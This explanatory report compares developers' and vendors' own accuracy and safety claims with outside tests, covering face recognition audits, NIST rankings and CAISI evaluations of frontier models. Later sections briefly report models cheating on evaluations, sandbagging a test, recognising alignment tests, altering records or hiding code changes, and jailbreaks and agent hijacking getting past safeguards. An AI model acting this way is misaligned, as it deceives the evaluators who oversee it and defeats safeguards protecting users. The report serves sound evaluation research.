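The order of the steps would affect the answer, because a stricter definition may matter more at one hospital than at another. The team would therefore have to repeat some steps in a different order and average the results. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85% between two separate groups, with an 80% chance of success, would take about 680 people with the disease in each group. Relabelling or changing the threshold reuses the same patients, so those steps need fewer.

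Schurz and colleagues have shown that the later steps are feasible, using mammograms from more than 6,000 women with cancer. They did not have the vendors' test images or a record of the vendors' unpublished tests, both of which the first two steps require. Vendors could decline to supply these, as several declined to take part in the Dutch comparison of X-ray products, so a regulator or a large buyer would have to make taking part a condition of sale.

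## Whether outside testing improves products

Outside testing may also lead vendors to fix the faults it reveals. The best-documented example involves software, sold alongside face matching, that guesses from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman.

### Naming three companies

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested the gender classifiers of Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sold its product as Face++. Existing collections of test photographs contained few dark-skinned women, so the researchers built a new one from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the three darkest types as "darker".

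In 2017 all three products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. Image quality can't fully explain this. The African portraits were often of lower quality than the European ones, but South Africa's were about as sharp, and *Gender Shades* reports that all three products also did worst on darker-skinned women in the South African portraits.

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to IBM, Microsoft and Megvii in December 2017 and named the companies publicly in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after the December notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

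| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, 2018 | Error on everyone, 2017 | Same, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 6.6% |

The collection included about 271 darker-skinned women. Microsoft's software misclassified about 56 of them in 2017 and four in 2018, while IBM's misclassified 94 and then 46. Both drops are too large to be due to chance.

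It is harder to show that the publicity caused the improvements. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they could have been improving just as fast from a worse start. But IBM, which improved least of the three companies named in *Gender Shades*, cut its error rate on darker-skinned women by 17.7 percentage points. To have improved as much, Amazon would have needed a 2017 error rate of 49%, about as bad as guessing. Microsoft and IBM also referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates. The study therefore probably sped up the fixes, though five companies are too few to show how often naming companies has this effect.

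The error rates leave out faces that the software failed to find. Buolamwini began this research after such a failure, when face software did not detect her until she put on a white mask. If a new version found fewer dark-skinned faces, its measured error could fall even though it served those people worse.

IBM also ran its own reconstruction of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the 17.0% that Buolamwini and Raji measured. IBM counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence, while the researchers counted every answer. Both figures could be correct, but IBM's would apply only to customers who also discarded answers below 99% confidence.

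The repairs had drawbacks too. According to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019), IBM said that working with Buolamwini had informed its new database of a million faces. IBM took the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr without asking the people in them. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) later warned that audits can harm the groups they are meant to protect.

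The improved products did not last long. The Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* reports that IBM has stopped making face recognition and analysis software, and that Microsoft decided to retire gender classification. The League, which Buolamwini founded, no longer distributes the test photographs because European privacy law now protects many of them, so the test is hard to repeat exactly.

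### Amazon's objections

Amazon responded to the second study within a day of its publication. Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at the company's cloud division, AWS, called the research misleading in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. In April 2019, 26 researchers, including a former principal scientist at AWS, published a reply and urged Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police.

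Wood objected that guessing someone's sex is a different task from matching faces, and uses different technology and training data. ITIF (2019), a technology think tank, made the same complaint about press coverage. The objection is valid against anyone who reads the 31% as a false-match rate, but it doesn't justify the errors of the gender classifier, which Amazon was also selling. VentureBeat quotes the 26 researchers' answer that bias in one system is "cause for concern in the other". That is a good reason to test face matching too, but not a substitute for testing it. NIST's 2019 study later found large differences between groups in many companies' face matching, so the concern was reasonable.

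Wood also complained that the study did not state its confidence threshold, and noted that Amazon recommends 99% for police work. But that recommendation is for face matching, not for classifying gender, where Buolamwini and Raji accepted whichever answer the software rated as more likely. A stricter rule would probably have lowered Amazon's error rate, as it did IBM's, but it is unlikely to explain why Amazon did so much worse than Microsoft, since the researchers treated both in the same way. Police may not follow Amazon's recommendation either. Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition* reports that the police force in Washington County, one of two known to use the software, had admitted that it did not.

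The objection that the test used an older version of Rekognition is correct. Amazon had updated the product in November 2018, three months after the test, so the published error rates did not apply to the version on sale in January 2019. They did apply to the version customers had been using in August 2018.

Wood reported that Amazon had tested the new version on more than 12,000 photographs, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. At an error rate of 31%, the software would have misclassified about 310 of the 1,000 African American women, which Amazon could hardly have overlooked. So the November version may have been much better, or the photographs may have been easier. Wood's post gives no error rates for gender, so readers can't tell which explanation is right. The 26 researchers also objected that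 ethnicity is a poor substitute for skin type, which varies widely within each group.

Wood also reported no false matches when Amazon compared parliamentary photographs with a million other faces at the 99% threshold. But he did not report how many genuine matches the software missed at that setting, and a strict enough threshold can eliminate false matches from almost any system.

### Falling error rates in NIST's tests

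NIST's tests cover far more companies over a longer period. In 2018 NIST reported that the best algorithms missed about 0.2% of people when searching good portraits in a gallery of 12 million, compared with about 4% in 2014. Both figures were measured without a threshold to limit false matches. By 2025 NEC's algorithm missed 0.07% in a gallery of the same size, with a threshold that limited false matches to 0.3% of searches. A threshold makes the task harder, so the software may have improved more than these numbers suggest.

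Part of the fall may come from changes to the photographs. In 2021, for example, NIST corrected for unsuitable images, such as tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and pictures on the wall behind the person, and every algorithm's miss rate fell as a result.

Better methods probably explain most of the improvement. Errors fell most between 2014 and 2018, as developers adopted deep learning. NIST had been publishing results under company names before then, so public ranking alone can't explain the sharp drop.

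Ranking still gives companies a reason to adopt better methods quickly. Biometric Update describes a NIST evaluation as a basic expectation, and sometimes a formal requirement, for many public and private contracts. A good result can also help an unknown company. *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026) reports that TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, rose rapidly up the one-to-many leaderboard soon after its first one-to-one test. The month before, the gaps between vendors had been narrowing, according to *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026).

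Vendors have made less progress on reducing differences in error rates between demographic groups. NIST has published these differences since 2019, yet Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that they persisted in September 2026. One possible reason is that a company can climb NIST's main rankings by missing fewer true matches overall, without reducing false matches in the worst-affected group. *Gender Shades*, by contrast, reported the error on darker-skinned women as its main result. The differences may also be harder to remove from face matching than from gender classification, though a few face-matching algorithms had already avoided large ones in 2019.

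In October 2026 NIST set a rule that new participants in the one-to-many test must first reach a minimum accuracy in one-to-one verification (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*). Software that often fails to recognise a person in a single pair of photographs is unlikely to find that person among millions, so the rule makes sense as a filter, but passing does not show that an algorithm searches well.

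Under the rule, a new entrant's presence in the one-to-many results will also mean slightly more than that the company took part. But if the weakest newcomers can't enter, the average error in the table may fall without any product improving, and a police force offered an excluded product won't find results for it there.

### What the tests leave out

Scores can rise because developers tune their products to the test. NIST lets developers submit a new algorithm every four months, so a company can see up to three sets of scores a year and keep the changes that raised them (NIST 2016). The photographs are private, so the company can't train on them directly. *Gender Shades* was easier to tune to. Buolamwini and Gebru had not released their collection before the second test, but they had described how to rebuild it from public portraits, and IBM did so. Part of the improvement could therefore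 be specific to well-lit official photographs. Testing on a second balanced collection, taken from ordinary snapshots, would have shown how much of the improvement carried over to everyday photographs.

Oosto and FaceTec have argued that NIST's tests don't suit their products. In Biometric Update's *Face biometrics vendors Oosto and FaceTec identify limitations to NIST FRVTs*, Oosto, which sells video surveillance software, complains that NIST does not test picking a face out of a crowd, the quality of video cameras or extreme angles. Oosto says even NIST's "wild" photographs are fairly clear and taken at face level in good light. Oosto has a commercial interest in this argument, but it asked NIST to create a suitable test. The evidence also supports its argument, because cameras caused nearly all the errors when the Department of Homeland Security tested complete systems on volunteers.

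Results from the street can also differ sharply from NIST's. Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, told Congress that 91% of the matches South Wales Police made in 2017 and early 2018 were wrong. That doesn't prove the algorithm was poor, because when few people in a crowd are on a watchlist, even an accurate algorithm can produce mostly false matches. But a buyer could not have learned this error rate from a leaderboard. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) sets out plans for a test on video, which would answer part of Oosto's complaint, though recorded video still wouldn't show how a particular customer's cameras perform. Burt (2026), in *Biometric testing gets tougher as real-world demands grow*, reports that test requirements are rising more widely, and names NIST, the Department of Homeland Security and European regulators.

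FaceTec objects that NIST tests only flat images, while its product builds a three-dimensional model of the face. The company claims one false acceptance in 125 million. To support that with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 375 million independent comparisons of different people with no false acceptances. Comparing every pair of people in a group of about 27,400 would produce that many comparisons, though they would not be fully independent. An outsider would have to scan all those people in three dimensions, so the company's figure is very hard to check.

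Vendors choose whether to take part in NIST's face recognition tests. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) rules out anonymous entry, so a vendor that expects to do badly can avoid embarrassment only by staying away. In its 2019 dispute with the researchers, Amazon said nobody could download Rekognition for testing because it ran across many computers in Amazon's own cloud. *Gender Shades* avoided this problem by using the products as an ordinary customer would. But Buolamwini told Congress that some vendors had responded to criticism by making such research harder, and that the work might expose researchers to prosecution under American computer crime law. By contrast, American pipeline operators must check their inspection companies' results.

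A cloud company can give every customer an improved model at once, but software on a customer's own computers improves only when somebody upgrades it. British police, for example, had gone about four years without an upgrade by December 2025. It is hard to tell how common this is in the United States. Police forces there did not report how their systems performed in use, according to Buolamwini in 2019.

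### Naming, ranking or enforcement

Publicly naming the companies tested has the best evidence of improving products. Three companies named in one study released better products within seven months, and the improvements were largest for the people the study had found were served worst. But those improvements were on one narrow task. NIST's rankings have covered many more products and have probably sped up progress in face matching, but there is no similar industry without public rankings to compare it with.

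Enforcement has changed how companies advertise and use the technology, but its effect on accuracy is unknown. In 2019 Buolamwini asked the FTC to treat failures like those she had found as unfair or deceptive business practices. IntelliVision could comply with its FTC settlement by improving its software or by claiming less. Outside tests before and after the settlement would show whether the software improved. The FTC's ban on Rite Aid's use of face recognition protected customers from false matches without improving the software.

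An experiment could directly measure the effect of publicly naming companies. A tester could examine 48 companies' products, send each company its own results, and publish the names and error rates of a randomly chosen half. After seven months, it would test all 48 companies' products again on new photographs. If 70% of the named companies fixed their worst faults and only 30% of the others did, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In the meantime, buyers would not know how the other 24 companies' products had performed, so the tester would have to publish those results as soon as the second test ended.

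## Frontier models: developers' scores against outside scores

For frontier AI models, the nearest equivalent of NIST's face recognition tests comes from another part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since September 2025, CAISI has published evaluations of several Chinese models. These models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so CAISI could test them on its own servers without the developers' help.

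### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind or eight

In April 2026 CAISI tested V4 Pro, a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In DeepSeek's own comparison, on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) that it chose, V4 was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI (2026) used its own suite of nine benchmarks and found V4 about as capable as GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

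| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% |
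| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Three maths contests (average) | School competition problems | 98% | 94% | 96% |

V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on the first three benchmarks. On the others, it was at most five points behind and sometimes ahead.

CAISI might have got lower results by running the model badly. To check its setup, it repeated one of DeepSeek's own tests, GPQA-Diamond, and got about the same score as the company. The difference between two months and eight came mainly from which tests each side chose, and every number DeepSeek published could be correct.

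The check is limited because GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions, while the hacking and programming tests require a model to work through many steps with software tools. A setup that suits the questions may not bring out a model's full ability on the longer tasks.

### How CAISI turns scores into a lag

CAISI combined the benchmarks using item response theory, a method from exam design. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is

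p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts ability to a points scale. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

V4 received 800 points and GPT-5.5 received 1,260. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times V4's (3^(460/200)). CAISI's later reports describe the scale as ten times the odds per 400 points, which would make the ratio 14. Each score has a margin of 28 points, so the true ratio could plausibly be from 10 to 16.

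GPT-5.5 would have a 58% chance of solving a task that V4 has a 10% chance of solving, and a 99% chance on a task where V4 has a 90% chance. On a benchmark split evenly between such hard and easy tasks, V4 would score 50% and GPT-5.5 79%, close to their actual scores on ARC-AGI-2. A large difference in ability can therefore look moderate in a table of percentages.

The method uses one number to describe a model's ability at everything, which fits V4 poorly. V4 tied with GPT-5.5 on one maths contest but solved fewer than half as many hacking puzzles. CAISI also gave equal weight to five fields, though hacking and abstract reasoning had only one benchmark each. As a result, the three benchmarks on which V4 did worst made up a third of the suite but carried half the weight. A suite with more science and maths would have shown a shorter lag.

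CAISI reports that it committed to its suite in advance and did not pick benchmarks by their results. That is an advantage over DeepSeek's selection, though a public list dated before the test would let outsiders confirm the commitment. CAISI was less careful in one chart, which shows DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks beside only those on which V4 trailed, and its full table is fairer.

V4 may have done better on familiar benchmarks because its training data included their questions or answers. PortBench and most of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are private, which fits that explanation. But V4 also did badly on the hacking puzzles, which come from a public platform, so it may simply be weaker at some kinds of work. CAISI estimated V4's hacking score from a subset of the puzzles, so that comparison is less certain.

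### The same benchmark, run twice

CAISI's other results allow more direct comparisons. In November 2025 it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the model's scores alongside those of older models. The models' developers had announced their own scores on two of the same benchmarks at launch.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified, developer | SWE-Bench Verified, CAISI | GPQA-Diamond, developer | GPQA-Diamond, CAISI |
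|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.9% | 63.0% | 85.7% | 86.9% |
| Opus 4 | 72.5% | 66.7% | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% | 56.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 66.0% | 54.8% | 80.1% | 79.3% |

CAISI's scores on the science questions were within about one point of the developers' scores. Its scores on the software bugs were 6 to 15 points lower than the developers', for both American and Chinese models. GPT-5 ranked above Opus 4 in the developers' figures but below it in CAISI's.

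CAISI attributes its SWE-Bench scores being lower than developers' mainly to differences in the instructions, the software that lets a model use tools, and the amount of text the model may process, so the gap is weak evidence that developers exaggerate. But a customer who runs the model with a simpler setup should expect a result closer to CAISI's.

Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested by then, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, both scored 40%, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. On one maths contest, Kimi scored highest of the seven models compared.

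### GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

When Z.ai, a company in Beijing, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it claimed that the model was the strongest open-source one on standard coding benchmarks and that its coding ability was between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) indicates that the first claim is probably true but gives good reason to doubt the second. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. On the public SWE-Bench Verified, the scores were 75.3% and 87.1%.

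Z.ai had limited its claim to "similar token consumption", meaning that the models process similar amounts of text. CAISI instead gave the models the same token limit, so a model that used fewer tokens may have had less chance to solve hard tasks. That could account for some of the difference, but on PortBench, GLM-5.2 also scored far below the older Opus 4.6.

CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA-Diamond and on a 2026 maths contest. Without the prompt wording that Z.ai recommended for maths problems, GLM-5.2's scores were 5% to 10% lower. An outside tester who didn't know about that wording could have wrongly accused Z.ai of inflating its results.

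Overall, CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months old. V4's lag was eight months, but the difference may reflect changes in the test suite rather than faster progress. CAISI's July results include no abstract reasoning test and add a second hacking test. On all the software, science and maths benchmarks, GLM-5.2 and V4 scored within about two points of each other.

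The choice of test mattered even more for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that K3 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the text ranking on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. A week after K3's release, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a joint test of the model's hacking ability.

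*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code. The best models achieved it on about 20.

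People may well like K3's answers as much as Sol's, so the vote and the hacking test don't contradict each other. Hacking scores from both developers and outsiders need some caution, because UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked sometimes tried to cheat.

In August 2026 Z.ai announced that a newer model, GLM-5.3, had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software flaws. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) describes this as narrowly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5, at 83.8%. CyberGym has about 1,500 tasks, so a difference of 0.7 points could easily be due to chance.

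The security firm Irregular later tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), that was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

A single figure for the gap between countries doesn't show how much it varies from test to test. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap between the best Chinese and American models at about 3%. In CAISI's May results, V4 was two points behind GPT-5.5 on the maths contests and 39 points behind on the hacking puzzles.

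### Objections to CAISI as a referee

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford attacked CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, its first of a Chinese developer. He objected that nobody can reproduce results from private benchmarks, and he called the evaluation industrial policy presented as science. Hartford has a stake in the argument because he builds models without the usual refusals.

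Private questions, like NIST's private face photographs, keep developers from training on the test. Critics can also check part of the V4 result, because anyone can download the model and run it on the public hacking puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, a separate organisation, supplies the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. But outsiders have to take PortBench on trust until CAISI publishes the detailed description it has promised.

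In the GLM-5.2 evaluation, CAISI ran Chinese models on its own servers but used cloud services for OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so its private questions left its control only when it tested the American models. Contracts may prevent anyone from keeping the questions or training on them, and nothing suggests that anyone did, but a neutral evaluator would want to rule it out.

The complaint about politics has a firmer basis. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that "American AI dominates". The centre has since changed its name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists helping to ensure American dominance of international standards among its duties. The model evaluations in NIST's list of publications since 2025 have all been of Chinese models, with American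 models included only for comparison.

This selection limits what readers can learn from the scores, though it doesn't make the scores wrong. Readers can compare CAISI's results with DeepSeek's or Z.ai's claims. CAISI also evaluates frontier models before release, but readers have no comparable series of results for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Even the reports on Chinese models depend on political permission. In June 2026, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish where possible and praised its comparisons with Chinese models. The GLM-5.2 assessment appeared in July.

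British results somewhat weaken the suspicion of bias. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, as CAISI had. It found V4 level with Opus 4.5, which was five months older than V4. On a longer simulated attack, V4 did worse than a model released seven months before it. UK AISI works closely with CAISI, so the two are not fully independent, but UK AISI used many tasks of its own. It acknowledges that its setup probably understates open-weight models' abilities slightly, because it made no special effort to get the most out of them.

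Hartford also complained that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models. That is not quite right, since CAISI had included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. His complaint about the lack of older American models is stronger, because comparing DeepSeek with them would have helped to show whether its weaknesses were unusual for a company at its stage.

### OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 4

American developers have faced similar disputes. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, when no other model had reached 2%. Epoch AI, the research organisation that built FrontierMath, tested o3 after its release in April 2025 and measured about 10%.

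An OpenAI researcher explained the company had tuned the released version for speed and everyday use. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version on its own puzzles, confirmed that the released model was different and used less computing power. OpenAI's December chart also included a lower figure close to Epoch's, but the company led with the higher one.

Epoch pointed out that the problems differed too, because OpenAI had used a set of 180 and Epoch a newer set of 290. This difference alone can't explain the gap. o3's 10% score on Epoch's set amounts to 29 problems, and even if all 29 had been among the original 180, it would have scored only 16% on that set.

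The dispute was more awkward because OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and answers. Epoch disclosed the funding only around the time of the o3 announcement. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the material. The change of version and computing power is enough to explain the fall from 25% to 10%, so the fall doesn't show that OpenAI broke the agreement.

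In Meta's case, too, the scores were for different versions of the model. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1,417 for the Maverick model on Arena, then called LMArena, which put it in second place. Meta disclosed in a note that the rating belonged to an experimental version optimised for conversation. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when Arena tested it.

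LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and changed its own rules. Meta replied that it experiments with many custom versions. Its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when Llama 4 was released, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team had used different versions for different benchmarks to get better results.

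*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the launch. This is the same kind of selection as testing a product at five hospitals and publishing the best result. If 27 equally good versions each had a typical random error of 10 rating points, the highest-scoring one would look about 20 points better than it was. Luck of that size is unlikely to explain a drop of 30 places, so the tuning for conversation probably mattered more.

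Outsiders could expose both gaps only after the public version was available. Until then, customers had only the developer's score for a model they couldn't buy.

### Looking for pairs on safety

All these disputes are about models' abilities. A comparable pair of safety figures would be, for example, a developer's and an outside tester's measurements of how often the same model helps with the same requests to write malware.

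CAISI could not make such a comparison for GLM-5.2, because Z.ai had published no results on the model's safeguards. Z.ai had also published none on hacking ability or on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads. CAISI tested DeepSeek's safeguards too, but compared them with those of American models rather than with any claim by DeepSeek. In the September 2025 tests, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common trick to get round refusals, while American models answered 8%.

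Safety results also depend heavily on the choice of test. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working exploits without a stated malicious purpose. A developer could publish only the first result, which would be accurate but could mislead readers about how the model responds to the second kind of request.

The first of those tests had only 30 requests. Even if a model refused all 30, it could still comply with nearly 10% of such requests overall, so the test couldn't confirm a developer's claim that safeguards almost never fail.

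Results also depend on what the tester counts as the product. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested the American models' safeguards with their developers' extra filters running, and tested the Chinese models without any. This setup matches what people get when they use the American services or run a Chinese model at home. It doesn't show which models would refuse more if all of them had the same filters or if none did.

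Competitors can test safeguards as well. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, but never got past those of protected Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. Anthropic may also have prepared Claude for the kinds of attack its staff know best. The result is still a useful warning about GLM-5.3, but it is a poor basis for ranking the two companies.

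A developer's score can be roughly compared with outside scores for one dangerous ability, exploiting software flaws. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, the test that uses flaws in Chrome's engine, and that this was more than double its predecessor's score. If the predecessor was GLM-5.2, Z.ai's score for it must have been below 27.2%. CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, and at 24% in a joint test with UK AISI. Both results are compatible with Z.ai's claim, but this is weak evidence of agreement because the claim gives only an upper limit.

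Z.ai presented the ExploitBench score as a selling point. A model that is good at finding flaws appeals to companies that want to secure their software, so developers do not always gain from a low score on a dangerous ability.

The most promising source of paired developer and outside scores was an exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer of 2025, each company ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better in simulations designed to elicit misbehavior, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than Claude to help with misuse. The favorable finding on o3 is fairly credible, since Anthropic had no commercial reason to praise a competitor's model.

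OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones, but were easier than o3 to trick into answering requests they would otherwise refuse. On factual questions designed to provoke invented answers, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's models declined less often and invented more answers. As with the threshold on a medical device, a company could make either kind of model look better by reporting only how often it declines or only how often it invents answers.

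Each company used its own tests, and neither tried to check the other's published figures. The exchange therefore produced outside results for several models, but no pair of developer and outside scores that can be compared like for like. All these evaluations together provide no such pair for safeguards or for how a model behaves when tempted, and only the rough one for ExploitBench.

A like-for-like comparison of a developer's score with an outside score would not need a large test. Suppose a developer claims that its model complies with 4% of harmful requests, and the true figure is 8%. An outsider testing about 230 similar requests would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The outsider would also need the developer's marking rules and the same version of the model with the same filters. For a closed model, only the developer can supply that version and those filters.

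## Whether the lesson carries over to safety evaluations

Outsiders have almost never measured a frontier model's safety the way its developer did and published the result. Anyone deciding how far to discount a developer's safety figure therefore has to reason partly from face recognition and medical imaging. Some differences between safety evaluations and tests in those fields are reasons to trust a developer's figure less than a vendor's, while others make outside tests less useful too.

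### Searching for the worst case

The accuracy of X-ray software is an average over many patients. If a product misses slightly more tumours at one hospital than at another, the vendor's claim is still roughly right. A safety tester, however, wants to know whether a model will do serious harm in any situation it is likely to meet. Anthropic, for example, has run models in simulated settings to find concrete examples of failures, such as altering records or hiding a code change, so that developers and evaluators could then measure them. It did not try to estimate how common such failures are.

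Testers have to search for rare failures because random sampling would miss them. If a model did something dangerous once in a million requests, a tester who tried 10,000 ordinary requests would have a 1% chance of seeing it, and would need about three million for a 95% chance. A service that handled 100 million requests a day would produce about 100 of these failures daily.

When a developer's tests find no problem, that therefore shows only that its staff looked and found none. An outsider with different methods may find one, and a single confirmed failure disproves a claim that a model never does a certain thing. One hospital's results can't disprove a vendor's average accuracy as conclusively, because its patients may be unusual. In this respect, outside testing is more useful for frontier models than for facial recognition or medical imaging.

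### Weak tests and missing answers

Weak elicitation makes a model look safer, so a developer that tests carelessly for dangerous abilities saves money and gets a reassuring result. This is a reason to discount that result more than a vendor's accuracy figure, especially for abilities that nobody wants to buy, such as helping to make a biological weapon.

The difficulty of the tasks matters as well as the effort. The Frontier Model Forum advises reviewers to look for tests so hard that they would miss risks within the model's reach. A model that fails 50 extremely difficult biology tasks would look harmless, even if it could help a novice with easier tasks that are still dangerous.

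Tests can also become too easy. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research had saturated: its models did too well for the tests to show how capable they were. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence. Once a model passes every test of a dangerous ability, its developer can no longer use those tests to show that the ability is missing, and has to rely on other evidence and judgement.

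Judgements about whether a frontier model is dangerous are hard to check because nobody has a collection of models known to be dangerous or safe, whereas in medical imaging a biopsy can settle whether a shadow on an X-ray was cancer. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators with extensive non-public data tried to establish how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They concluded that much of the evidence the company had redacted had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain.

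The lack of known answers weakens both developers' claims and outsiders' verdicts, but outsiders can still check the reasoning. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines its review anticipated. No test score could have resolved the dispute, because it was over an argument.

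### When the model recognises the test

By 2025 researchers had seen one model identify a test of its alignment and another fail a chemistry test on purpose. That year METR checked whether OpenAI's GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming. It had an AI system review the model's written reasoning and asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, though the review detected many cases of cheating. Both methods required OpenAI's cooperation, and METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

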